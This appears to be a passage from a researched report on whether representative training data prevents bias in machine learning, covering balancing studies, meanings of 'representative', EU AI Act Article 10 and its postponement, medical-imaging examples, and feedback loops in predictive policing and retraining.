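In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) studied a different task, outlining organs on CT scans. They trained some models only on women's scans and others on the same number of men's scans. In one collection, the model trained on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys than the model trained on men. But in the other collection, the model trained on men scored 1.25% higher on women's left kidneys than the model trained on women.

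Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of the scans matters more than the sex of the patients. In the collection where training on women hurt men's results, men's kidneys varied more in volume, with a standard deviation of 80 millilitres compared with 69 for women. A model trained on scans of men may therefore have learned more about unusual kidneys of either sex. Latent separation can't explain this one-sided result by itself, because the distance between the two groups is the same in both directions.

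The small advantage for women's kidneys needs replication because the researchers made 64 comparisons by sex and age, using a threshold that about one in 20 would pass by chance.

### When balancing works

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They define a group as a combination of a label and another attribute, such as blond men or women who are not blond. One of their methods, which Sagawa and colleagues had also used on CelebA, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Another keeps all the examples but selects those from small groups more often.

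The table shows accuracy on the combination where each model did worst.

| Task | Ordinary training | Discarding data | Reweighting | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Land birds and water birds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 69.9% |

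Simple balancing came close to GDRO, or slightly beat it, on every task except the one with pairs of sentences. In that task, words such as "never" were a misleading clue that the two sentences contradicted each other, but they appeared in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues think balancing discarded too much useful data for the sake of fixing a minor problem.

Reweighting depended more on safeguards against overfitting than discarding data did. When the researchers removed most of these safeguards, accuracy on the worst combination fell by 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with discarding. All the methods also needed validation data with group labels. When the researchers chose between versions of a model by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points.

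The study shows that a small balanced training set can be better for rare combinations, such as blond men, than a large unbalanced one. This casts doubt on the common advice to "just collect more data". But the study didn't compare discarding pictures of women with collecting new pictures of blond men, so it doesn't show whether a large balanced set would be better still.

Balancing also works less well by another measure. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced COCO and imSitu so that each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men. They then applied their test in which a second classifier guesses a person's gender, where 50% accuracy is no better than chance.

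| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender guessed correctly from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed correctly from model outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (percentage points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Before measuring amplification, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, so that ordinary mistakes would not affect the comparison. Amplification is therefore not simply the difference between the first two rows.

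By this measure, balancing did not reduce amplification. Tianlu Wang and colleagues think the models used features that nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. If children also appear more often with women than with men across the dataset, a model that treats a child as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women.

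Two details weaken the result. The second classifier was given the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and detailed scores can reveal more about gender even if the model's final answers are no more biased. Balancing also made gender harder to guess from the outputs, by 7 points in COCO and 2 in imSitu, although it reduced the gender information in the labels by more.

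### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from using "balancing" for different changes to the data. Alloula and colleagues changed the number of women in the training set without trying to change how often women had the disease. Idrissi and colleagues made every combination of group and label equally common, which breaks the link between group and label. Adding women at random would not break a link between being a woman and having blond hair, so the success of one method is little evidence of whether the other works.

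The studies also measured different things. Idrissi and colleagues measured a model's mistakes on blond men, while Tianlu Wang's team measured what a model's outputs revealed about a person's gender. A model can make fewer of those mistakes while its outputs still reveal gender.

It also matters whether researchers added data or only replaced it. Alloula and colleagues kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed, so each additional X-ray of a woman replaced one of a man. If accuracy on women stays the same, an X-ray of a man is as useful for diagnosing women as an X-ray of a woman. A larger dataset could still help women, whatever its mix of men and women, because in the scaling law σ_g would be close to zero for women but τ_g could be large. In the book review data, by contrast, the researchers added reviews of women's books without removing any others, and those reviews had a large effect.

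Earlier training can hide how much a group's results depend on its share of the training data. In the main experiments by Alloula and colleagues, even the models trained on a set with 0% women had earlier been trained on data in which about half of the patients were women. When the researchers trained models in a single round instead, the effects were up to about ten times as large as when they had adjusted only the last layer. A developer who starts with a model that already handles a group well will probably gain less from adding that group's data than one who starts from scratch.

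The remaining differences probably depend on whether groups share the patterns that matter for the task. Fluid around the lungs may look much the same in women and men, while front and side X-rays show it differently. Chen and colleagues found that training a separate income model for each sex raised error rates for both, because each model lost useful examples from the other sex. Where the patterns differ, as with animals and vehicles, data from other groups is a poor substitute.

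### How a developer could tell in advance

The simplest check is to train on a quarter, a half and all of the existing data and plot each group's error. If a group's error is still falling steeply as the full dataset is reached, more data will probably help. The developer can find out which group's data lowers the error by keeping the number of examples from one group fixed while varying the number from the others.

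Rolf and colleagues tried a version of this on book reviews. They fitted their scaling law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the mix of genres for a new training set. On average, this mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than proportional or equal shares did, without raising overall error. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a new set eight times the size of the pilot ranged from almost zero to 82%. A pilot can show whether a group needs more data, but it isn't reliable for setting an exact share.

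A developer who plans to fine-tune an existing model can also measure the distance between groups in the model's representation and compare it with the distance between random halves of the data. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two large radiology models. The distances suggested balancing the data by type of scan before sex or race. Balancing by type of scan raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference.

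If a group's error rate has levelled off but is still high, the developer should check the labels and look for missing information before collecting more of the same data. In the census data, the income model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs and 16% of high-earning men in the same jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might narrow that difference.

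All these checks need labelled examples from the group. A developer whose data includes no women can't plot a learning curve for women or measure how much their examples differ from men's. Even where a group's share of the training data doesn't affect its results, the developer has to collect enough data from the group to find that out.

A more decisive experiment would enlarge one dataset in three separate ways, adding 5,000 examples from the group with the worst results, 5,000 from other groups, or 5,000 chosen at random. Researchers would repeat this for many groups and tasks, with and without pretraining, after experts had checked the test labels. They would first publish a prediction for each group based on its distance from the others. If the group's own examples helped more than other people's only when that distance was large, the hypothesis would reliably guide decisions about whose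 data to collect. If they helped more even when the distance was small, developers would have reason to seek out data from the group regardless of the model's representation.

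## What counts as representative, and what the law requires

A developer trying to collect representative data has to know when the data is representative enough. The EU's AI Act will soon make this a legal question, because it requires data for "high-risk" systems to be "sufficiently representative" without defining the phrase. Statisticians have used "representative" in conflicting ways for more than a century.

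### A word with nine meanings

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer told a congress in Berne that a survey didn't have to count everyone. According to *The First Controversy*, a history of the dispute over this idea, he argued that part of a population was enough if the surveyors chose it carefully to reflect the whole in miniature. He called this the "representative method".

"Representative" also took on other meanings. Kruskal and Mosteller (1979), in *Representative sampling*, began a series of articles on how people use the term, starting with non-scientific writing. *Statistics and language* reports that Kruskal and Mosteller identified nine definitions in common use. Some are little more than praise for the data. Others are distinct, specific claims, for example that a sample mirrors the population, includes every kind of case, or is good enough for a particular purpose.

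Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, write that the meaning of "representative" is contested in politics too, where people demand that a parliament resemble its voters. They connect the word to a warning about "suitcase words", which pack several meanings together. A company that calls its dataset representative may mean only a narrow claim about proportions, while its customers take it as a promise of fair treatment.

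In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) surveyed the literature and found that machine learning writers often use "representative" without specifying which meaning they intend. They think the distinction between data that mirrors a population and data that covers every kind of case is especially important for AI.

### One hospital, four datasets

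Suppose a company is building a tool to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays for one city hospital and can pay radiologists to label 6,000 X-rays. The city's residents are 20% children, 60% adults under 65 and 20% older people. The hospital's X-ray patients are 5% children, 45% adults under 65 and 50% older people, because older people fall ill more often and most sick children go elsewhere. Pneumonia appears on 5% of children's X-rays and 10% of everyone else's.

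The table shows how many X-rays the company would need from each age group under four meanings of "representative". The figures in brackets are the expected number of those X-rays that show pneumonia.

| Meaning | Children | Adults under 65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miniature of the city | 1,200 (60) | 3,600 (360) | 1,200 (120) |
| Equal numbers from each group | 2,000 (100) | 2,000 (200) | 2,000 (200) |
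| At least 150 pneumonia cases from each group | 3,000 (150) | 1,500 (150) | 1,500 (150) |
| A match to the hospital's patients | 300 (15) | 2,700 (270) | 3,000 (300) |

The number of children varies tenfold, and no sample satisfies two of the meanings at once.

Most residents never have their chest X-rayed at the hospital, so a sample that mirrors the city's population suits this tool badly, even though it sounds the most democratic. If the sample instead has equal numbers from each group, its makeup depends on how the company defines the groups. Splitting the over-65s into two groups, for example, would make four groups of 1,500 X-rays each and raise older people's share from a third to a half.

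The target of 150 cases is arbitrary until somebody decides how precise the results need to be. The company could reach it with fewer X-rays by searching the hospital's archive for children with pneumonia. But pneumonia would then be more common in the data than among patients, and the tool would overestimate its probability unless the company corrected for this.

None of these samples necessarily gives the lowest average error either, as the earlier calculation with a 75/25 split showed.

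### Data for learning and data for testing

The best choice also depends on whether the company will use the X-rays to train the tool or to test it. For training, the best mix is whichever one produces the best tool. A lopsided training set can be adequate, because a group's share of the data sometimes hardly affects how well the tool works for that group. For testing, the company needs a mix that lets it measure how well the tool works for each group.

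Suppose the finished tool misses pneumonia in 30% of the children who have it and in 10% of everyone else. It will miss about 10.5% of all cases on a test set that matches the hospital's mix of patients, and 16.7% on a test set with 150 cases from each group. Both figures are correct for their own mix of patients, but the hospital should expect the tool to miss about 10.5% of cases.

However, the matched set contains only 15 children with pneumonia, too few to estimate precisely what share of them the tool misses. The margin of error is roughly 23 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 150 children.

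The company can get both results from the set with 150 cases per group. Children account for 2.6% of the hospital's pneumonia cases, so the hospital's average is 2.6% × 30% + 97.4% × 10%, or about 10.5%. Weighting can't make 15 children as informative as 150, so a test set should usually contain more than a proportional share of small groups, with the results weighted afterwards.

The weighting works only if the company knows the hospital's actual mix of patients. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers software that needs safety certification, says more generally that nobody can show a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown.

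Representative training data may prevent a performance gap, but a developer needs suitable test data to find out whether it did, and neither kind of data helps much if the labels are wrong.

### Which population, and which groups

The company based its calculations on one hospital. Suppose a second hospital buys the tool, and 60% of its X-ray patients are children, 25% are adults under 65 and 15% are older. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the tool will miss about 19% of pneumonia cases there. A dataset that matched the first hospital's patients doesn't match the second's, and it may stop matching the first's if a nearby children's clinic closes.

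Publishing an error rate for each group lets each buyer work out the average error rate for its own patients. But this assumes the tool works equally well on similar patients in both hospitals, which may be false if their X-ray machines differ.

The company also has to choose which groups to count. To find k cases in a group that makes up a share s of patients and has the disease at rate r, it needs records from about k/(s × r) patients. For 150 children with pneumonia at the first hospital, that is 150/(0.05 × 0.05), or 60,000 patients. If a tenth of the children belong to an ethnic minority and have pneumonia at the same rate, the company needs records from 600,000 patients to find 150 cases among them. No single hospital can supply enough data for every combination of age, sex and ethnicity.

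A developer therefore has to set priorities, and demographic groups aren't always the most urgent, as Alloula and colleagues found with types of scan.

Missing records make even a group's share of patients uncertain. Suppose the hospital has recorded ethnicity for 60% of its patients, and 6% of those belong to a minority. The minority's share of all patients could be anywhere from 3.6%, if none of the other patients belong to it, to 43.6%, if they all do. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower end, but it will be 6% only if the minority makes up the same share of the patients with missing records.

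The hospital could ask patients their ethnicity, though some may refuse to say. It could guess from surnames, as the St George's admissions program did, but the errors would mainly affect people whose surnames suggest the wrong ethnicity. Or it could have an algorithm group similar X-rays without using ethnicity, which may show which kinds of X-ray the tool gets wrong but not whether the patients affected belong to a minority.

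### The wording of Article 10

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the data rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page, which isn't legally binding, leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", making the duty look stricter than it is.

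The paragraph also requires data to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. That could mean proportional shares, equal shares or enough cases from each group. Paragraph 4 requires data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, which favours data that match the place where the system will be used.

The pneumonia company could defend several of its four samples under this wording. The matched sample fits paragraph 4 best, but a regulator might reasonably object that 15 children with pneumonia are too few. Under paragraph 3, developers can meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so the company could keep the matched sample and add a separate collection of children's X-rays.

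Other parts of Article 10 address faults that a better mix of people can't fix. Developers must state what they assume their data measures. The makers of the health algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues would have had to state that they were using cost to stand for need, which might have prompted someone to question it. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and act against those biases.

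Article 10 sets the same standard for training and test data, although the two have different uses. The words "in view of the intended purpose" probably allow developers to treat them differently. For high-risk systems built without training a model, the requirements apply only to the test data.

### A later start

Developers don't have to comply with these requirements yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026.

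Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Omnibus left paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 unchanged, so the meaning of "sufficiently representative" is no clearer despite the delay.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is put on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the developer changes its design significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that once a developer has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

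A developer could therefore keep selling a tool trained on poor data to private clinics without changing it, but retraining the tool on better data might count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know who belongs to each group. EU data protection law puts ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may normally process only on narrow grounds. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them.

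The conditions require that processing be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The developer must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed requiring only that processing be necessary, but Parliament and the Council both insisted on the stricter wording.

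Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. This is true of the newly included organisations, but developers of high-risk systems will still have that obligation under Article 10 once it applies, and they can use the exception now to prepare.

Two of the safeguards could hinder good testing. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent the developer from giving the records to an independent auditor, who would have to rely on the developer's own results. Deletion protects patients, but if a hospital with different patients later adopts the tool, the developer may have to collect ethnicity data again to repeat the comparison. Both safeguards are reasonable protections against the misuse that critics of data collection fear, so a regulator would have to weigh them against the value of outside checks.

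### The missing standards

The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Omnibus cites delays in writing these standards as one reason for moving the dates.

A planned standard on datasets, prEN 18284, deals most directly with representativeness. It will include metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, according to the project description in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a companion standard on bias, prEN 18283, as still under development, although a related standard on quality management came out in 2026.

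James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, leads the group that is writing both. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), show that the work was still unfinished in June 2025. They had the words "help welcomed" next to the part of the draft on measures of bias. The group had no plans to standardise the exception for sensitive data, partly because it didn't know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

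*Standardised bias?* discusses whether European standards bodies can legitimately settle matters of fundamental rights. Engineers can calculate how many children a test needs for a given margin of error, but whether a 20-point gap between children and adults is acceptable is a moral and political choice. A committee that writes the answer into a technical standard makes that choice for everyone.

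### Medical devices may leave Article 10

The pneumonia tool would almost certainly count as a high-risk medical device, so Article 10 should apply to it from August 2028. But it may never apply, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed reforming medical device law so that the AI Act's requirements would no longer cover devices automatically. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the requirements would then apply to devices only if a further EU act explicitly imposed them.

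Parliamentary committees considered a similar move for the Omnibus. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. The group also argued that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The final Omnibus moved only machinery, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the dispute to shift mainly to the reform of device law.

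That reform isn't yet law. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but Health Action International raised a similar concern about the exemptions.

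### American guidance and professional recommendations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale, has approached the problem mainly through guidance. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning, including that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe who is in their data and report how a device performs for different groups of patients. Such guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can use other methods to show that a device is safe and effective.

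STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published recommendations in December 2024 that emphasize documentation. The project asks dataset creators to explain who is in the data, who may be missing and how they recorded people's characteristics. Developers who use the dataset should then check their model on the groups most at risk of harm. By this standard, the company could use the sample that matched its hospital, provided it disclosed the shortage of children and tested the tool on them separately.

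Documentation is useful even when people disagree about what "representative" means, because a buyer can compare the dataset with its own patients. But this works only if companies publish the information, and Walston's call for more thorough reporting on commercial radiology AI suggests that many don't.

### Hidden problems in a balanced dataset

Even when a dataset represents the right people, a model trained on it can learn to rely on image features that aren't signs of disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes skin images from two clinics, one specialising in cancer and the other in general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth. A model trained on both sets could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. In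 another case, a model had learned to associate doctors' ink marks on the skin with malignant lesions, and gave 40% more false positives when marks were present.

Suppose rulers appear in 400 of 500 pictures of cancer and 50 of 500 pictures of harmless lesions. A classifier that labeled every picture with a ruler as cancer and every other picture as harmless would be right on 850 of the 1,000 pictures. If the patients in both groups had the same mix of ages, sexes and skin tones, checking those characteristics would not reveal the problem. The classifier would still miss a cancer that a patient photographed at home with a phone and no ruler.

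Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), a tool to find such problems before training. It checks for attributes, such as the presence of a ruler, that are risky because they would help predict the label and a model could detect them in the input.

When the researchers tried it on a set of medical images, the attributes with the highest risk were the image's height and width and the year of collection. Image size has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic a picture came from. When they tried it on health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, clinical specialty had the highest risk, and for several tasks it was riskier than the patient's sex or race.

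These results support counting a broader set of groups, including those defined by camera, clinic or year. They don't show that a model trained on the data would use the risky attributes. An audit like this also can't detect that a group is missing, because people who aren't in a dataset leave no pattern in it. It would complement a comparison between the dataset and the population served, but can't replace one.

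### What a testable rule would contain

To test whether a developer has complied with Article 10, a regulator would need to know where the system will be used and on whom. For the pneumonia tool, that means a list of hospitals or types of hospital, with evidence of each one's mix of patients. The regulator would also have to specify which groups the data must represent, including those defined by technical factors such as the make of X-ray machine, and explain what to do when a hospital hasn't recorded this information.

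A limit on errors comes next, along with a minimum number of test cases, because a tool that should fail can pass a small test by luck. Suppose a tool may miss no more than 20% of pneumonia cases in any age group during testing. The company's tool misses 30% of cases in children, so it should fail. It would still pass about 30% of the time if the test included 15 children with pneumonia, but less than 1% of the time if it included 150.

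The regulator would have to decide whether to limit the gap in error rates between groups or the error rate for each group. If the maximum gap were 10 percentage points, the company could comply by making the tool worse for adults, so that it missed 20% of their cases and 20 to 30% of children's. Making the tool worse for adults wouldn't help the company meet a maximum error rate for each group, but that limit may be hard to meet for patients whose illness is difficult to see on any X-ray.

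Rules for training data could be looser. If a tool passes a demanding test on every group, the exact make-up of its training set matters much less, and a fixed quota could stop developers from collecting extra cases from a group that is hard to classify. A record of where the data came from, who is missing and what the labels measure would still help explain a failure.

Finally, the rule would need to specify who runs the test and when to repeat it. A developer that has seen the test cases can tune its tool to them, so an independent body should hold them. The rule should require a new test when the tool is retrained, used with a new type of X-ray machine or sold to a hospital with many more children, because the old result may no longer apply to the tool or its patients.

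## Whether bias grows when a model's outputs shape later training data

A model's outputs may affect the data later used to retrain it by changing which events people record, who keeps using the service and which labels the next model learns. A small bias could then grow with each round of retraining, even if the original dataset represented everyone. Most of the evidence for such feedback loops comes from mathematics and simulations, because researchers have rarely followed one in a working system.

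Feedback loops also differ in speed. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) explains that deciding which cases to sample changes the data after a delay. A prediction that changes the outcome itself, as a low house price estimate might, takes effect immediately.

### Patrols and the records they produce

Police departments use predictive policing software to decide where to send patrols, based on past crime records. But those records depend partly on where officers have looked for crime. In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but in the police records for 2010, two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many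 drug arrests as other areas.

The researchers then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, to the city's drug crime records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. So far, the algorithm was only repeating a bias in the records. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. Its predicted crime rates for targeted areas then rose further and further above those for other areas.

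In *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol told Mic that it excludes drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the argument isn't specific to drugs, because even representative crime data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed patrols. That would happen if extra patrols find extra crime and nobody corrects for it, but the simulation's 20% figure was assumed rather than measured.

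### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model of the loop. One officer covers districts A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day.

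If the districts have equal crime rates, the patrols should split evenly. Instead, they settle on a random split that depends on the starting records. District A's long-run share of patrols follows a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls for A and B. The table shows what this implies and what happens if the crime rates differ slightly.

| Starting balls, A and B | Crime rates, A and B | Correct share of patrols for A | Long-run share for A |
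|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10% and 10% | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely |
| 6 and 4 | 10% and 10% | 50% | 45% to 75%, about two times in three |
| 500 and 500 | 10% and 10% | 50% | Almost always 45% to 55% |
| Any | 10% and 11% | 48% | 0% |

In the last case, an even split of patrols adds 11 black balls for every 10 red ones. This sends more patrols to B, which increases B's lead, until B eventually gets all the patrols.

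This can take a very long time, though. On average, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour, the officer would need about three million daily patrols before B received two-thirds of them. The result is therefore a poor guide to real cities whose districts have nearly equal crime rates.

The feedback loop is faster when the rates differ more and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland districts with the most records. Each record had a 1% chance of expiring every day. In proportion to its incidents, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

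Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose reports don't depend on where officers patrol. Suppose that reports and patrol discoveries count equally and that both match the true crime rates. The researchers' formula then gives the busier Oakland district 59.9% of patrols, about three percentage points too many. Accurate reports would therefore remove most of the error in the urn model. But in simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports. Residents of some areas may also report fewer crimes because they distrust the police.

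To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover, with a probability equal to the chance that the officer was sent to that district. Suppose both districts have a 10% crime rate and A gets 90% of the patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's leaves about nine in each, which reflects their equal crime rates. A police department could filter its records this way without changing the software. In simulations, the filter brought PredPol's predictions close to the correct ratio, though they still fluctuated a lot.

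A large, accurate starting dataset helps when the districts have equal crime rates, as the 500-ball case shows. When the rates differ, it only delays the drift. The filter deals with the cause, but it needs some patrols in every district and assumes officers search equally hard everywhere. If they stop and search more people in A, they will find a larger share of A's crimes, and the filter won't correct for that.

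### People who stop using a model

People may stop using a speech recogniser that often makes errors on their accent. The developer then has fewer recordings of that accent, so the next version may make even more errors on it and drive away more of its speakers. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) worked out when this loop widens the accuracy gap between groups.

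In their model, a group's next number of users is

λ_next = λν(R) + b,

where λ is its current number of users, R is its average error, ν(R) is the share of users who stay at that error and b is the number of new users. Take k groups that start with equal numbers and equal errors. After some rearranging, the researchers' condition for them to drift apart is

ν + ρs/k > 1.

Here s is how steeply retention falls as error rises, and ρ is how much the groups' errors change when their shares of the data change. It is large if improving results for one group makes results much worse for another.

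In one of the paper's examples, a model outputs a single number. Half of its users want −1 and half want 1, and a user's error is the squared distance from the number they want. The model that minimises average error outputs 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. If the share of users who stay is e^(−R), both ν and s are 0.37 at that point, and ρ is 4. The left side of the condition is 0.37 + 4 × 0.37/2, or 1.10, so a small lead in size for one group grows by about 10% a round. This happens because the model shifts towards the larger group, whose members then become less likely to leave. If users were half as sensitive to errors, the left side would be 0.74, and the groups would return to equal size.

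Starting with representative data doesn't prevent bias from growing when a model's outputs shape its later training data. In one simulation, a classifier started with 1,000 users in each of two groups and similarly high accuracy on both. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight lead, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the other. But this feedback loop depends on a conflict between the groups. If one model can serve both well, they stay balanced, so a more flexible model may be enough to prevent the problem.

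Hashimoto and colleagues propose a different remedy, distributionally robust optimisation. Unlike GDRO, it doesn't require group labels. It ignores examples whose loss ℓ is below a threshold η and squares the excess for the rest, so the model minimises the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)². With a threshold of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 count as 0, 0.01 and 0.25. The worst predictions therefore dominate training, and a badly served group is likely to have many of them. In the two-group simulation, this method kept accuracy on the smaller group at about 80%.

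Mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so the method can give them a lot of weight. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the ones who have faced discrimination.

They also tested the idea with 1,000 survey responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers copied tweets written in African-American or standard American English, using an autocomplete system, and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation of repeated retraining based on these answers, the remedy raised the share of African-American English users who stayed from 0.70 to 0.85 and left the other group slightly worse off.

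These workers typed whichever dialect the researchers assigned them, and they answered a question instead of actually leaving. The test makes the loop more plausible but can't show how often it happens. The loop also matters mainly for services that people can choose to leave, and a defendant, for example, can't opt out of an inaccurate risk score.

### Outputs that become training examples

When people post pictures online with tags from an image model, a developer may later collect those tags and train on them as if humans had written them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how far bias can grow this way. In their example, a model has to label pictures of female healthcare workers as "nurse" or "doctor", but nothing in the pictures shows which is correct. Two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse".

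A model that always gives its top answer will call every woman a nurse. This is the same forced choice that amplifies bias within a single training run. If this model supplies 80 of every 100 new labels and people supply the other 20 correctly, the nurses' share will rise from 67% to 93%. A model that instead samples its answers, saying "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, will keep the share at 67% on average, though the randomness again lowers accuracy somewhat. Sampling also preserves any bias already in the data.

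Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the growth. Suppose each round adds m labels from people and k from the model, and a model's predictions are never more than δ further from neutral than its training data. (The proof measures bias with a single number, such as the share of predictions that are "nurse", and δ is the largest change in that number from data to predictions.) Then total amplification can never exceed

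((m + k)/m) × δ.

If people supply 20% of new labels and δ is one percentage point, the bias can't grow by more than five points, however many times the developer retrains. If they supply half, the limit is two points. If people stop adding labels, there is no limit. The proof assumes that δ doesn't rise as the dataset grows.

In an experiment with pictures of objects, half of them dogs, bias stayed well within the limit. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved. This classifier always gave the label it rated most likely. Taori and Hashimoto suggest it was stable because classifiers that fit their training data perfectly can behave as if they were sampling when they are unsure.

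The loop was less stable on imSitu, the set of activity pictures in which Zhao and colleagues found amplification. For activities with a moderate skew towards women, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the model predicted women 97% of the time. Of this 27-point increase, 20 points occurred before any model trained on another's outputs. For activities with more men, predictions shifted towards men.

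The researchers also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on completing sentences, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text. Feedback can also move a measure in a harmless direction. With the search method, the share of toxic completions started below the level in the data and fell from 14.5% to 11.5%.

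In all these cases, the new pictures or prompts kept coming from the same population, and only the labels or completions changed. Collecting pictures of a representative mix of people would not stop this loop if a biased model labelled them, but a continuing supply of accurate human labels would limit it.

### When generated data replaces real data

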